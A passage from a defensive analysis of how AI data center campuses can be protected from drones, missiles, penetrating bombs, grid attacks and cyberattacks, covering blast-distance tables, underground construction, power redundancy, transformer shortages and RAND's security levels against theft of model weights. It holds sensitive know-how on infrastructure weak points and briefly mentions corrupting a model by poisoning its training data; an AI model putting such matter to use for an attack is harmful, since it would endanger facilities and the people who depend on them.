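Any base can defend itself against a hostile act, whether or not it has covered status. But the inspector general describes this as a right to protect the installation and nearby military forces, so it may not extend to a company's chillers.

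The inspector general also found a situation much like that of a leased data center. The guards at the Navy's office at the Newport News shipyard in Virginia were contractors, so they could not operate counter-drone equipment even if the site had covered status. The December 2025 law removed that restriction for contractors who have a Defense Department contract and complete the training. A lease would not by itself make a tenant's guards eligible, but a separate security contract might.

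The military's authority to jam or shoot down drones may be the largest protective advantage of building on a base, if a service grants the site covered status and supplies the equipment. A company can buy fences, cameras and armed guards for a private site, but it can't buy that authority. The advantage applies mainly to small drones, and it may not last as long as the lease. The authority expires at the end of 2030, about two years after the data center at Dugway could start running under a 50-year lease, though Congress has extended the authority several times.

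## Reinforced buildings and underground construction

Any air defense a data center is likely to get will let some weapons through. The damage they do depends partly on how well the buildings are protected, and the options range from fishing nets to tunnels under a mountain. The cheap measures help against small drones and near misses. Only great depth helps against heavy bombs designed to penetrate the ground, and a deep data center still needs surface openings to release its heat.

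### How blast weakens with distance

An explosion in the open sends out a wave of high pressure that weakens quickly as it spreads. Engineers compare explosions of different sizes by their scaled distance:

Z = R/W^(1/3)

R is the distance in meters, and W is the weight of the explosive in kilograms of TNT equivalent. Explosions with the same Z produce about the same peak pressure. Because of the cube root, eight times as much explosive only doubles the distance at which the blast produces a given peak pressure.

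For a Shahed's 50-kilogram warhead, the cube root of W is about 3.7, so Z is about 2.7 at 10 meters and 10.9 at 40 meters. The Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025), which governs how far the military keeps its munitions from other buildings, lists the pressure and typical damage at several scaled distances. Interpolating between them gives:

- **At 10 meters:** about 140 kilopascals (kPa). An ordinary building would collapse or come close to it.
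- **At 40 meters:** about 13 kPa. The damage would come to between 10% and 20% of the cost of replacing the building.

By comparison, a 90-mile-an-hour wind exerts about 1 kPa, though a blast lasts only milliseconds. The table converts the department's values into distances for a Shahed and for a 450-kilogram warhead, about the size a large cruise missile carries.

| Peak pressure | Damage to an ordinary building | Distance from 50 kg | Distance from 450 kg |
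|---|---|---|---|
| 186 kPa | Total destruction | 9 m | 18 m |
| 83 kPa | Close to total destruction | 13 m | 27 m |
| 24 kPa | Half the replacement cost or more | 26 m | 55 m |
| 16 kPa | About 20% of the replacement cost | 35 m | 73 m |
| 12 kPa | About 10% | 44 m | 91 m |
| 8 kPa | About 5% | 58 m | 122 m |

These figures probably overstate the damage one drone would do to a large data center. A drone that exploded 10 meters from one end of a 200-meter hall would wreck that end, but at the far end the blast would do little more than break windows, and data halls have few windows. A small warhead's blast also ends sooner than that of a large store of munitions, so it does less damage at the same peak pressure.

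A wall that faces the explosion has to withstand more than the pressures above because the blast wave reflects off it. Values in *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, a US military handbook, imply nearly three times those pressures at 10 meters and about twice at 40 meters. Weapon fragments can also fly much farther than the damaging part of the blast. The table is for buildings, so it is little help in predicting damage to a chiller's thin metal fins.

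### Nets and screens

Nets are the lightest protection. JIATF-401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a short guide from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, recommends hanging them over power equipment, along with tensioned cables, wire mesh or fishing line. These can snag a small drone or force its pilot to take a harder route. TWZ's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center* shows a Russian attack drone caught in a net over a supply road in Ukraine. A company in the United States can hang a net without the special authority it would need to use a jammer.

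A drone may still explode when it hits a net, so the distance between the net and the equipment behind it matters. For one kilogram of explosive, a net 10 meters from a chiller gives a Z of 10, which limits the pressure on the chiller to roughly 15 kPa. A net three meters away gives a Z of 3 and a pressure of more than 100 kPa. To get a Z of 10 against a Shahed, the owner would need to stop it 37 meters away, with a barrier strong enough to catch an aircraft weighing about 200 kilograms.

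Steel mesh or bars on a frame can stop heavier drones than fishing line can, but chillers need free airflow, so the barrier must have gaps, and fragments can pass through them. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes metal frames for nets around Moscow's electrical equipment, including a major substation. It also cites a leaked document in which the Russian oil company Rosneft admitted that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

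Owners can also hide equipment from a drone's camera. JIATF-401 shows a tent over a data center's backup generators and suggests decoys. These measures may confuse a pilot looking for a target on a screen, but they have no effect on a drone that flies to coordinates taken from an old satellite image.

### Walls, separate halls and fire

A thick concrete or earth wall beside a generator stops fragments and rifle bullets but gives less protection against blast, which flows over the top. The Department of Defense finds barriers effective against fast, low-flying fragments but not against burning debris falling from above. It does not let the military put munitions closer to public roads or occupied buildings just because a barrier stands between them. A badly designed wall can add to the flying debris.

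Space between buildings is often a better investment. If buildings are about 120 meters apart, a 450-kilogram warhead that hits one would cause only about 5% blast damage to its neighbor. A site as large as the Abilene campus has room for such gaps. The added distance would slow a training run very little, because light travels 120 meters through fiber in about 0.6 microseconds. Including the gaps in the original site plan costs almost nothing, but adding them after construction is almost impossible.

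Interior walls can limit the damage from an attack to one hall. WBDG's *UFC 3-340-02 Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions* summarizes a public US military manual that covers ways to keep an explosion from spreading from one part of a structure to another. Ordinary fire walls aren't strong enough to do this, but they can contain the fire that follows.

Smoke is harder to contain. Meduza warned in *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) that soot might have reached Yandex's supercomputers through cooling systems that draw in outside air. Yandex later said the machines were unharmed, but soot could enter any hall that draws in air near a fire. Liquid-cooled halls need less outside air, and dampers can shut the intakes when smoke is detected.

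A fire compartment also needs its own drains and power switch. In the UAE, firefighters cut all the power to an AWS facility. If they could safely isolate a single hall, the others might keep running. An attacker with enough weapons can still hit the halls one by one, or the equipment they share.

### Direct hits and stronger roofs

Distance helps only if the weapon misses. In a direct hit, R is close to zero and the damage figures above no longer apply. The explosion shatters the concrete it touches and can throw pieces off the inside of a slab even when the slab holds. It may also open a hole that lets in fire and later weapons.

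Designers normally size roofs to carry snow, and the Department of Defense gives 2.4 kPa as the upper end of the usual range. The blast pressure from a Shahed exploding 10 meters away is nearly 60 times that. A reinforced concrete roof can stop small drones, the bombs they drop and falling debris from interceptions. A second, sacrificial roof above it can set off a larger warhead before it reaches the concrete. However, a three-meter gap gives a scaled distance (Z) of only 0.8 for 50 kilograms of explosive, so the lower roof still has to be very strong.

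Chillers often stand on the roof, which complicates reinforcement because concrete directly above them would trap the hot air they blow out. The owner can move them to the ground or build a heavy frame over them that leaves room for air to flow.

The US Air Force long doubted that hardened construction was worth the money. TWZ reports that in 2023 General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the service's chief of staff, noted that American 2,000-pound bombs had gone through the roofs of Iraq's hardened aircraft shelters. His objection is sound if the enemy has such bombs and can deliver them accurately. It is weaker against cheap drones, which are now the more common threat, because a much lighter roof can stop them.

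### Shallow burial

A few meters of earth absorb fragments and most of the blast from a near miss. The military stores munitions in concrete magazines under a layer of earth, and at the required spacing an explosion in one almost never sets off the contents of the next. The Department of Defense still warns of damage to the magazines' doors, front walls and ventilators. A buried data center would have similar weak points, and far more of them because of its cooling.

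Three meters of soil press on a roof with about 53 kPa, more than 20 times the heaviest normal snow load. The roof would need thick beams and closely spaced columns, which get in the way of long rows of server racks. A building covered this way should survive many drone strikes if its entrances and cooling do too, but it would not keep out a bomb designed to penetrate the ground.

### Penetrating bombs and deep tunnels

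A penetrating bomb has a heavy, narrow steel body and a delayed fuse, so its momentum carries it through soil, rock or concrete before it explodes. A 200-kilogram Shahed drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour has about 0.25 megajoules of kinetic energy. The largest American penetrating bomb, the GBU-57, weighs about 13,600 kilograms and has about 600 megajoules at 300 meters a second. That is more than 2,000 times as much energy, and the bomb's narrow nose concentrates it on a small area.

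Published accounts usually say the GBU-57 bomb can penetrate about 60 meters, though hard rock stops it much sooner than soil does. A tunnel has to be deeper than the bomb can reach because, according to the Department of Defense, a buried explosion produces the strongest ground shock. Designers therefore start from the heaviest bomb they expect, estimate how deep it could go in the local rock, and add a margin for shock.

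The best-known test of deep tunnels took place in Iran. On June 22, 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs, 12 of them on Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that most estimates place 80 to 90 meters under a mountain. The other two hit the shallower halls at Natanz. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews at Fordow had aimed at two ventilation shafts. Iran had capped the shafts with concrete, so the plan was for one bomb to break each cap and others to follow it down.

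U.S. officials have disagreed about how much damage the strikes did. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the sites. In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon estimated a setback of one to two years. Some of these statements are compatible, because a country that loses its best plant may still be able to use another. International inspectors had not entered Fordow by the end of 2025, so outsiders could not check the condition of the halls.

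The United States hit the tunnels at Isfahan with cruise missiles rather than the large bombs. CNN reported that Caine had told senators the tunnels were too deep for the bombs. Satellite images showed damage around the entrances. Depth can therefore protect a site from even the heaviest conventional bombs while its entrances remain exposed.

Fordow is an imperfect comparison for an underground data center. Its centrifuges spin so fast that vibration alone could ruin them, while servers on shock-absorbing mounts should survive better. But Fordow probably needed only a few megawatts of power, so its shafts could be small. A gigawatt data center would need much larger openings.

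If a weapon got into a tunnel, the rock would make the explosion worse. The Department of Defense describes very high, long-lasting pressures and blast waves that travel throughout an underground storage facility. Separate chambers, bends and blast doors can limit these effects but require more digging.

For a campus in the United States, 80 meters of rock would mostly protect against the GBU-57, an American bomb. No other country is publicly known to have both a bomb of that size and a stealth bomber to deliver it. A hostile state is more likely to use cruise missiles or drones, which require much less cover, or nuclear missiles, which may destroy a facility at any practical depth. A design basis threat for the site would specify which of these attacks the builders should plan for.

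### Getting rid of a gigawatt of heat

A 1 GW data center has to get rid of 1 GW of heat for as long as it runs. A surface facility releases the heat to the surrounding air, but an underground one first needs pumps or fans to carry it to the surface.

A cubic meter of water absorbs about 42 megajoules when it warms by 10 degrees Celsius, so removing 1,000 megajoules every second takes about 24 cubic meters of water per second. At three meters per second, that flow requires a pipe more than three meters wide, and another to bring cool water back. Air cooling would take more than 80,000 cubic meters of air per second. Even at 10 meters per second, that would require openings with a total area larger than a soccer field. Water is therefore the only realistic choice for most of the heat.

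The water then has to release the heat at the surface. If cooling towers release it entirely by evaporation, they use about 36,000 cubic meters of water a day, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, save the water but take up more space and need more fans. A cold lake, river or sea can replace the towers, leaving an intake and an outfall to protect.

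All these outlets are at or near the surface, where drones can reach them. An underground reservoir could cover a short interruption, but it would need about 86,000 cubic meters of water (34 Olympic swimming pools) for each hour of full operation at the same temperature rise. That might allow an orderly shutdown or a quick switch to other outlets, but it would not keep the site running through days of repairs.

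Burial therefore protects the chips well but does little to keep the site running. At Epoch AI's prices, the servers and network equipment in a gigawatt campus are worth roughly $26 billion, so saving them may be enough to justify burial. An owner who also wants the site to keep running has to spread out the cooling and outdoor power equipment and build spares for both.

### Underground data centers today

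Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) notes that companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. Nearly all are far smaller than an AI campus.

Pionen, in Stockholm, is one of the most famous underground data centers. The internet company Bahnhof opened it in 2008 in a former civil defense bunker under about 30 meters of granite, after blasting out about 4,000 cubic meters of rock to enlarge the space. Its backup generators supply about 1.5 megawatts, enough for around a dozen modern AI racks.

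Lefdal Mine, on the Norwegian coast, is the underground data center closest in scale to an AI campus. It opened in 2017 in a former olivine mine. Its owners have advertised a potential capacity of more than 200 megawatts, though it used less at the start. Cold water from the neighboring fjord removes the heat, but few places have a large empty mine next to deep, cold water.

In China, the technology company Tencent put part of a data center in tunnels dug for the purpose in the hills of Guizhou. It began trial operation in 2018, about a year after work started. Tencent planned for around 300,000 servers across the whole site, which might draw about 100 megawatts.

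Most of these sites reused space that had already been excavated, so their costs reveal little about the cost of digging enough space for a gigawatt data center. Singapore's Jurong Rock Caverns, which store oil 130 meters underground, offer a rough guide. They cost S$950 million for 1.47 million cubic meters of storage, or about US$500 per cubic meter, and took about seven years to build.

The Abilene campus was to have about 370,000 square meters of floor space for 1.2 GW. With ceilings eight meters high, that is about three million cubic meters, twice the volume at Jurong. At Jurong's price per cubic meter, the excavation would cost around $1.5 billion. Inflation, wide access tunnels, lining and ventilation could easily double or triple this, but the total would still be small compared with the roughly $45 billion that Epoch AI's figures imply for a 1.2 GW campus.

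Construction time is a bigger obstacle. A company could shorten it by digging several caverns at once or opening them in stages. But a project that took close to Jurong's seven years would finish long after competitors' surface campuses, and the delay could cost more than the digging.

### Plans in the UAE and Russia

The strikes of 2026 have made two governments look seriously at hardening. Much of what they have discussed is still only a proposal.

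The UAE planned to build a 5 GW AI campus on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that it will now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase, the 1 GW Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead at the original site with some changes to protect it from air attack. That site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

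According to Reuters' sources, officials are considering building some of the other facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The redesign includes interceptors and jammers, and will likely also include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and its details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost.

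Most of the UAE is flat desert, and its mountains are in the north and northeast. Moving data centers there would require new power lines and a new way to get rid of heat in a very hot climate. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that the government is also considering putting parts of Dubai's new airport underground, so the data centers may have to compete for tunneling crews.

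In late August, Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. The head of one hosting company told the newspaper Kommersant that some data centers were already strengthening the defenses around their outdoor equipment, Antoniuk reports.

After the October strikes, Russia's Digital Development Ministry approved recommendations for data centers. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) describes three categories. K1 covers sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, K2 covers sites that matter to a region or an industry, and K3 covers corporate sites whose loss would mainly hurt their owners. According to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically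 important data centers underground* (2026), the recommendations apply to both existing and new data centers, regardless of who owns them.

Existing sites should be made harder to see from the air and given layered defenses. Strategic sites still under construction should go underground or into bunkers. The ministry sensibly wants the protective structures to keep cooling and power running as well as the server halls, which is the hardest part. Operators have already begun putting up nets. The Insider reports that the full set of measures could raise customer prices by as much as 10%, which seems low if the measures include many new bunkers.

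Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, plans to build underground data centers and is discussing one with the mining company Nornickel, according to unnamed sources in Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). One source at Rostelecom called burial the last of three levels of protection, after a backup copy of the data at another site and computing spread over several locations. This order makes sense for a cloud company, because copying data costs much less than building a bunker. It suits AI training less well, since a copied checkpoint is of little use without another campus to run it on.

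| Measure | Country | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nets at data centers | Russia | Installation under way |
| Less visibility from the air | Russia | Recommended for existing sites |
| Bunkers or underground halls | Russia | Recommended for strategic sites under construction |
| Rostelecom's underground data centers | Russia | Planned, according to company sources |
| Several locations instead of one | UAE | Likely, according to Reuters' sources |
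| Blast-resistant concrete | UAE | Likely, according to one source |
| Underground halls | UAE | Under consideration |
| Mountain sites for sensitive data | UAE | Under consideration |

It is unclear whether any of the data centers planned on American federal land will have blast walls, reinforced roofs or underground halls. JIATF-401 offers its guide as general advice, not a standard, so it does not bind tenants. The Army could still ask for changes to the design at Fort Bliss. Wide gaps between the buildings would be among the cheapest changes if requested before construction, because the parcel is larger than the whole Abilene site.

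## Protecting power, cooling and network links

A campus can be out of action for months even if every chip is intact. Yandex's three AI supercomputers survived the strikes of October 2026 but were still not running about two weeks later. Chips need electricity, cooling and, for most work, a network connection at the same time. One failure can stop everything, because pumps and chillers run on electricity, and operators control both power and cooling over a network.

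### When duplicates fail together

Suppose that power, cooling and communications each work 99% of the time and fail independently. The site runs only when all three work, which is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97% of the time.

Now suppose the owner duplicates each system, and either copy can carry the full load. Both copies are down at the same time 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time. Each pair then works 99.99% of the time, and the whole site works 99.97% of the time.

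| Design | Time working | Downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 99% | 88 hours |
| Three systems, no duplicates | 97.03% | 260 hours |
| Three systems, all duplicated | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |

The last row is valid only if the two copies fail independently, but one explosion or fire can disable two copies that stand side by side. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that knocks out both power supplies, and repairs take 100 days. That would add an average of 24 hours of downtime a year, about nine times as much as ordinary breakdowns cause. The owner would probably have many years without an attack and then lose more than three months at once.

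A third transformer in the same yard would further reduce the risk from breakdowns but would not protect against this attack. Moving the second transformer far enough away that one weapon could not hit both would help much more, though an attacker with several weapons could still do so.

### How long each measure keeps a site running

| Measure | What it protects against | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
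| UPS batteries | A break in supply while generators start | 1–2 minutes |
| Large battery bank | Loss of outside power | Usually a few hours |
| Stored diesel | Loss of outside power | Often a day or two, longer with deliveries |
| On-site gas plant | Loss of the grid | Weeks or months, while gas arrives |
| Second grid connection | Loss of one line or substation | Weeks or months, during repairs |
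| Spare transformer | Loss of a transformer | Cuts a wait of years to weeks |
| Walls around outdoor equipment | Gunfire and fragments | Can avoid months of repairs |
| Distance between duplicates | A single hit | The second copy works throughout the repairs |

Diesel is practical for short outages. Generators burn about 250,000 liters an hour for each gigawatt they supply, so a two-day reserve for a gigawatt campus would fill nearly five Olympic swimming pools. An operator who cut the load to a tenth by shutting down most of the computers could make the same fuel last 20 days.

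**A second grid connection** needs no on-site fuel, but it must be able to carry the whole load and should come from a different substation by a different route. It doesn't help in a regional blackout, when both connections lose power.

Walls around large transformers have to contain fire as well as stop bullets, because the transformers hold a lot of oil. Wide gaps between transformers also help keep fire from spreading. Opaque fences hide equipment from people outside.

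**Cooling** is easier to protect if each hall has its own pumps and chillers, because damage to one set stops only one hall. Rented chillers can arrive by truck within days, but a gigawatt campus would need hundreds of them. Sites with evaporative towers also depend on outside water. At the rate calculated earlier, a one-day reserve for a gigawatt campus would fill about 14 Olympic pools.

**Network links** are usually the quickest to repair, since crews can often splice a broken fiber cable within a day. Contracts with two telecom companies don't guarantee two separate routes, because the companies may rent fibers in the same cable. A satellite link is far too slow to replace the main fiber, but it can carry alarms and control messages.

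### Waiting for transformers and turbines

Large transformers are among the hardest parts to replace. The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* reports that delivery usually took 5 to 16 months in 2010. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in Power Magazine. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports an average of 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that switches and isolates circuits.

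The wait has not noticeably shortened since. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts who put it at up to four years for high-capacity units. In November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported that orders could take more than three years.

*US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University finding that the shortage of transformers and other grid equipment could worsen, with supplies falling well behind demand as early as 2027 and acute shortages by 2030. Data centers may cause as much as two-thirds of this shortage, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026), and transformer supply would fall 25% short of demand if trade were disrupted.

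These waiting times apply to an ordinary buyer. After an attack, a large technology company could divert a transformer from another of its projects or pay someone else to give one up. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Trapnell that data center developers can already pay a premium for speed. A campus that pays it gets its transformer sooner, but makes a utility wait longer.

Keeping a spare transformer is the simpler answer. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service gave factory prices of $2 million to $7.5 million for high-voltage transformers, and Power Magazine reports that power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019, so the largest might cost around $13 million today. If the $27 billion of servers and network equipment at a campus like New Carlisle lasts five years, it loses about $15 million of value a day, whether or not it is running. A spare that prevents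 the loss of one day of full operation would roughly pay for itself.

A spare transformer has to match the one it replaces. Utilities have built their networks over decades, and most large transformers are custom designs that can't replace one another. The builder of a new campus can avoid this problem by ordering identical units. Large transformers are also hard to move. One 345-kilovolt model weighs 435 tons, and in 2015 the United States had fewer than 20 railcars able to carry 500 tons or more. The owner should therefore store the spare near the site, but away from the transformers it would replace.

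The government and the utilities have tried to speed up transformer replacement. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security tested a lighter, more adaptable transformer that crews could install within days. The three prototypes worked well at a Texas substation, but the manufacturer had received no commercial orders by May 2015. Utilities also have a program for sharing spares, but members are required to share only after a terrorist attack for which the president has declared an emergency. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* proposes a national reserve of key grid components and priority access to transformers for the most important data centers.

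Gas turbines take even longer to get. In July 2026 GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) puts the company's output at about 20 GW a year, so the 116 GW backlog is nearly six years of production, though more than half of it is reservations that may not become firm orders. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that delivery times across the industry had reached five years (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). S&P Global reported in June that Siemens Energy had sold its production until fiscal 2028, and Jaffe (2026) reported that the company's backlog had grown to 69 GW by August.

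A campus that generates its own electricity also has to protect its generators. Several smaller turbines are safer than one or two large ones because losing one removes less of the power supply.

### The attacks at Metcalf and in Moore County

The 2013 attack on Metcalf, a large substation near San Jose, California, shows how much the outcome of an attack depends on spare capacity. On April 16, gunfire damaged most of the substation's transformers. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2013) put the damage at $15.4 million but recorded no injuries and no customer outages. Grid operators had rerouted power around the substation. Repairs took 27 days, according to press reports.

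On Saturday, December 3, 2022, gunfire disabled two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cutting power to about 45,000 customers. Crews working around the clock replaced several large pieces of equipment. Duke Energy (2022) reported that power was back for everyone by the end of Wednesday, a day earlier than the company had expected.

In *Questions for the Record*, Aysta (2023) told Congress on Duke's behalf that the repairs cost $4.55 million and that the company had no estimate of the economic losses from the outage. The fences and locks at the two substations were mainly meant to stop thieves and keep people away from dangerous equipment. Duke planned to spend $535 million over four years on substation security across six states.

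Repairs at Metcalf cost more than three times as much as those in Moore County, but customers kept their power because the grid could deliver it by other routes. A campus that draws all its electricity through one substation would be more like Moore County, and might not have a utility's stock of spares. Even Duke can't count on having a matching spare for every transformer. Aysta listed trailer-mounted transformers as a stopgap, but a gigawatt campus would need far more capacity than a few of them can provide.

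The Metcalf attack led to the first mandatory national standard for the physical security of the grid, CIP-014, which federal regulators approved in November 2014. Transmission companies must identify their critical substations, assess the threats to them and carry out a security plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*. Outside experts review the work. By February 2018, NERC had audited about 45% of the companies with critical substations and found no major failures.

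The standard covers only substations whose loss could destabilize the wider grid. After Moore County, regulators asked NERC to review it, and NERC decided not to widen its scope. The latest version, CIP-014-4, instead sets stricter rules for how companies decide which substations are critical, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. NERC's board adopted it in June 2026 and sought federal approval in July. A substation that serves a single campus would probably fall outside the standard, leaving its protection to the owner and the utility.

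In January 2019, California became the first state with rules to protect its local distribution grid from terrorist attack, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Physical Security of Electric Infrastructure (R.15-06-009)*. *Security and Resilience for California Electric Distribution Infrastructure* (Battis, Kurtovich and O'Donnell, 2018) had advised against fortifying every site, because most incidents were thefts, vandalism and trespassing, and a local grid with alternative routes could survive the loss of a substation. A single campus has fewer alternative routes, so it has more reason to fortify its essential equipment.

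### Power plans at the federal sites

How far the on-site generation planned at the federal sites would protect a campus depends on what still has to come from outside.

| Plan | Main source | Still needed from outside | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah | Gas plant, batteries and grid | Gas or grid power | Adds a second source |
| Savannah River, at first | Gas plant | Gas | Mostly exchanges grid power for gas |
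| Savannah River, later | Nuclear plant | Fuel every year or two | Large reduction |
| Fort Bliss | Probably gas turbines | Gas | Replaces the grid if there is no connection |
| Military microreactors | Small reactors | Fuel every few years | Large reduction, but only for small loads |

At Paducah, NextEra's 2 GW gas plant will connect to the grid, so the 1.8 GW campus should be able to draw on both. The Department of Energy says the batteries will provide up to 2.6 GW, but not for how long. If they can run at full power for four hours, as many grid batteries can, they could supply the campus for nearly six hours. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reports that about 1.2 GW of the 1.8 GW is for computing and gives a completion date of 2032, a year later than the department's.

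An on-site power plant is useful in a blackout only if it can disconnect from the grid and keep running. It should also be able to start without outside power. Many plants can do neither, so the government would have to write both requirements into its leases.

The power plant at Savannah River would have about twice the capacity the data center needs, so the computers could keep running with half the plant out of service. The campus would depend on gas until the nuclear plant in NNSA's plan opens. After that, it could run for a year or more on the fuel in the reactors. But large reactors normally shut down when they lose their connection to the grid, so the campus would still need backup power.

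Gas pipelines run mostly underground, which protects them from storms and most gunfire, but they can fail at the same time as the grid. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas shut down both gas wells and power plants, and the blackouts that followed cut power to equipment that supplied the plants with gas. A campus with both a pipeline and a grid connection is still better off than one with either alone.

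The Army's nine-base offer requires 14 days of power for the base. A gas plant can supply that only if its pipeline keeps working or it has fuel in storage. A base that needs 50 megawatts would use about four million liters of diesel in 14 days, which is manageable. A gigawatt campus would need about 100,000 cubic meters of liquefied gas over the same period, more than half the cargo of a large tanker ship. The 14-day requirement covers only the base, so the data center could still lose power.

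Microreactors are small nuclear reactors that typically produce up to about 20 megawatts and run for years without refueling. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Army to have a reactor operating on a base in the United States by September 30, 2028. That November, the Army named nine bases it was considering for microreactors. Three of them, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and Joint Base Lewis-McChord, are now offering land for data centers. The Air Force has planned a reactor of up to 5 megawatts at Eielson in Alaska, which is also offering land to developers.

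A gigawatt campus would need about 50 reactors of 20 megawatts each. Five could power a 100-megawatt military section like the one the Army wants first at Fort Bliss, and one could keep security systems, control rooms and a few server racks working through a long outage.

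## Cyberattack and the theft of models

Fences, blast walls and air defenses do not stop an attacker who comes in through the network. The attacker may be in another country and may first break into a San Francisco office or a supplier, so moving the campus to an Army base makes little difference. Once inside, the attacker could copy model weights, corrupt a model during training or shut the campus down.

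### What a remote attacker could do

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to get into a company computer, gain the access rights of somebody who works with the weights, copy the files and send them out before anyone steps in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, lists 38 methods a thief could use, from stealing passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

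RAND also counts one or two leading models whose weights have permanently leaked. LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers, and the French company Mistral confirmed in early 2024 that one of its models had leaked. In both cases outsiders already had copies, so nobody needed to break into a data center.

**Sabotage of training.** An attacker may be able to do harm without stealing a model, by altering its training data or code. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it automatically and have people review anything suspicious. They concede that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

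Ordinary chip faults could also hide sabotage. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that many defective chips pass factory tests and then silently produce wrong results. An operator who finds strange errors in a training run will probably suspect a faulty chip before sabotage.

The systems that run cooling, fire suppression and door locks get less attention than the servers. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that someone who took control of them could essentially shut down all the computers.

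In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at about 30 Ukrainian substations, cutting power to roughly 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A data center campus therefore needs manual controls and staff who have practiced using them. It also needs safety devices that software can't override, because replacing a damaged chiller or transformer takes much longer than closing a breaker.

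### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skill and access. For each class, it defines a security level that would likely stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
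| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during computation, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, verified hardware, eight layers |

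The most capable states can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year but only a handful of the SL5 type. At SL5, weights that are not serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection. Staff supervise everyone who enters, and the company makes its own hardware and software or gets them from an extremely reliable supplier. The eight layers have to be independent, because they would add little protection if one administrator's password opened several of them.

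In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a top state had made a priority. SL5 is therefore based on rough expert judgment about a system that nobody has built or tested.

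The scale covers only the theft of weights. A company could reach SL4 and still leave its chillers or its training data poorly protected.

### Work toward SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard, which concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to arrange. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and aim to stop sabotage and disruption as well as theft.

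They want every computer with a network path to the weights kept in a room built to US government rules for its most sensitive intelligence. Such a room has an unbroken barrier on all sides, no windows if safety codes allow, and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. If staff leave protected material accessible, someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes, so the guards in the earlier example, who needed six, would be too slow.

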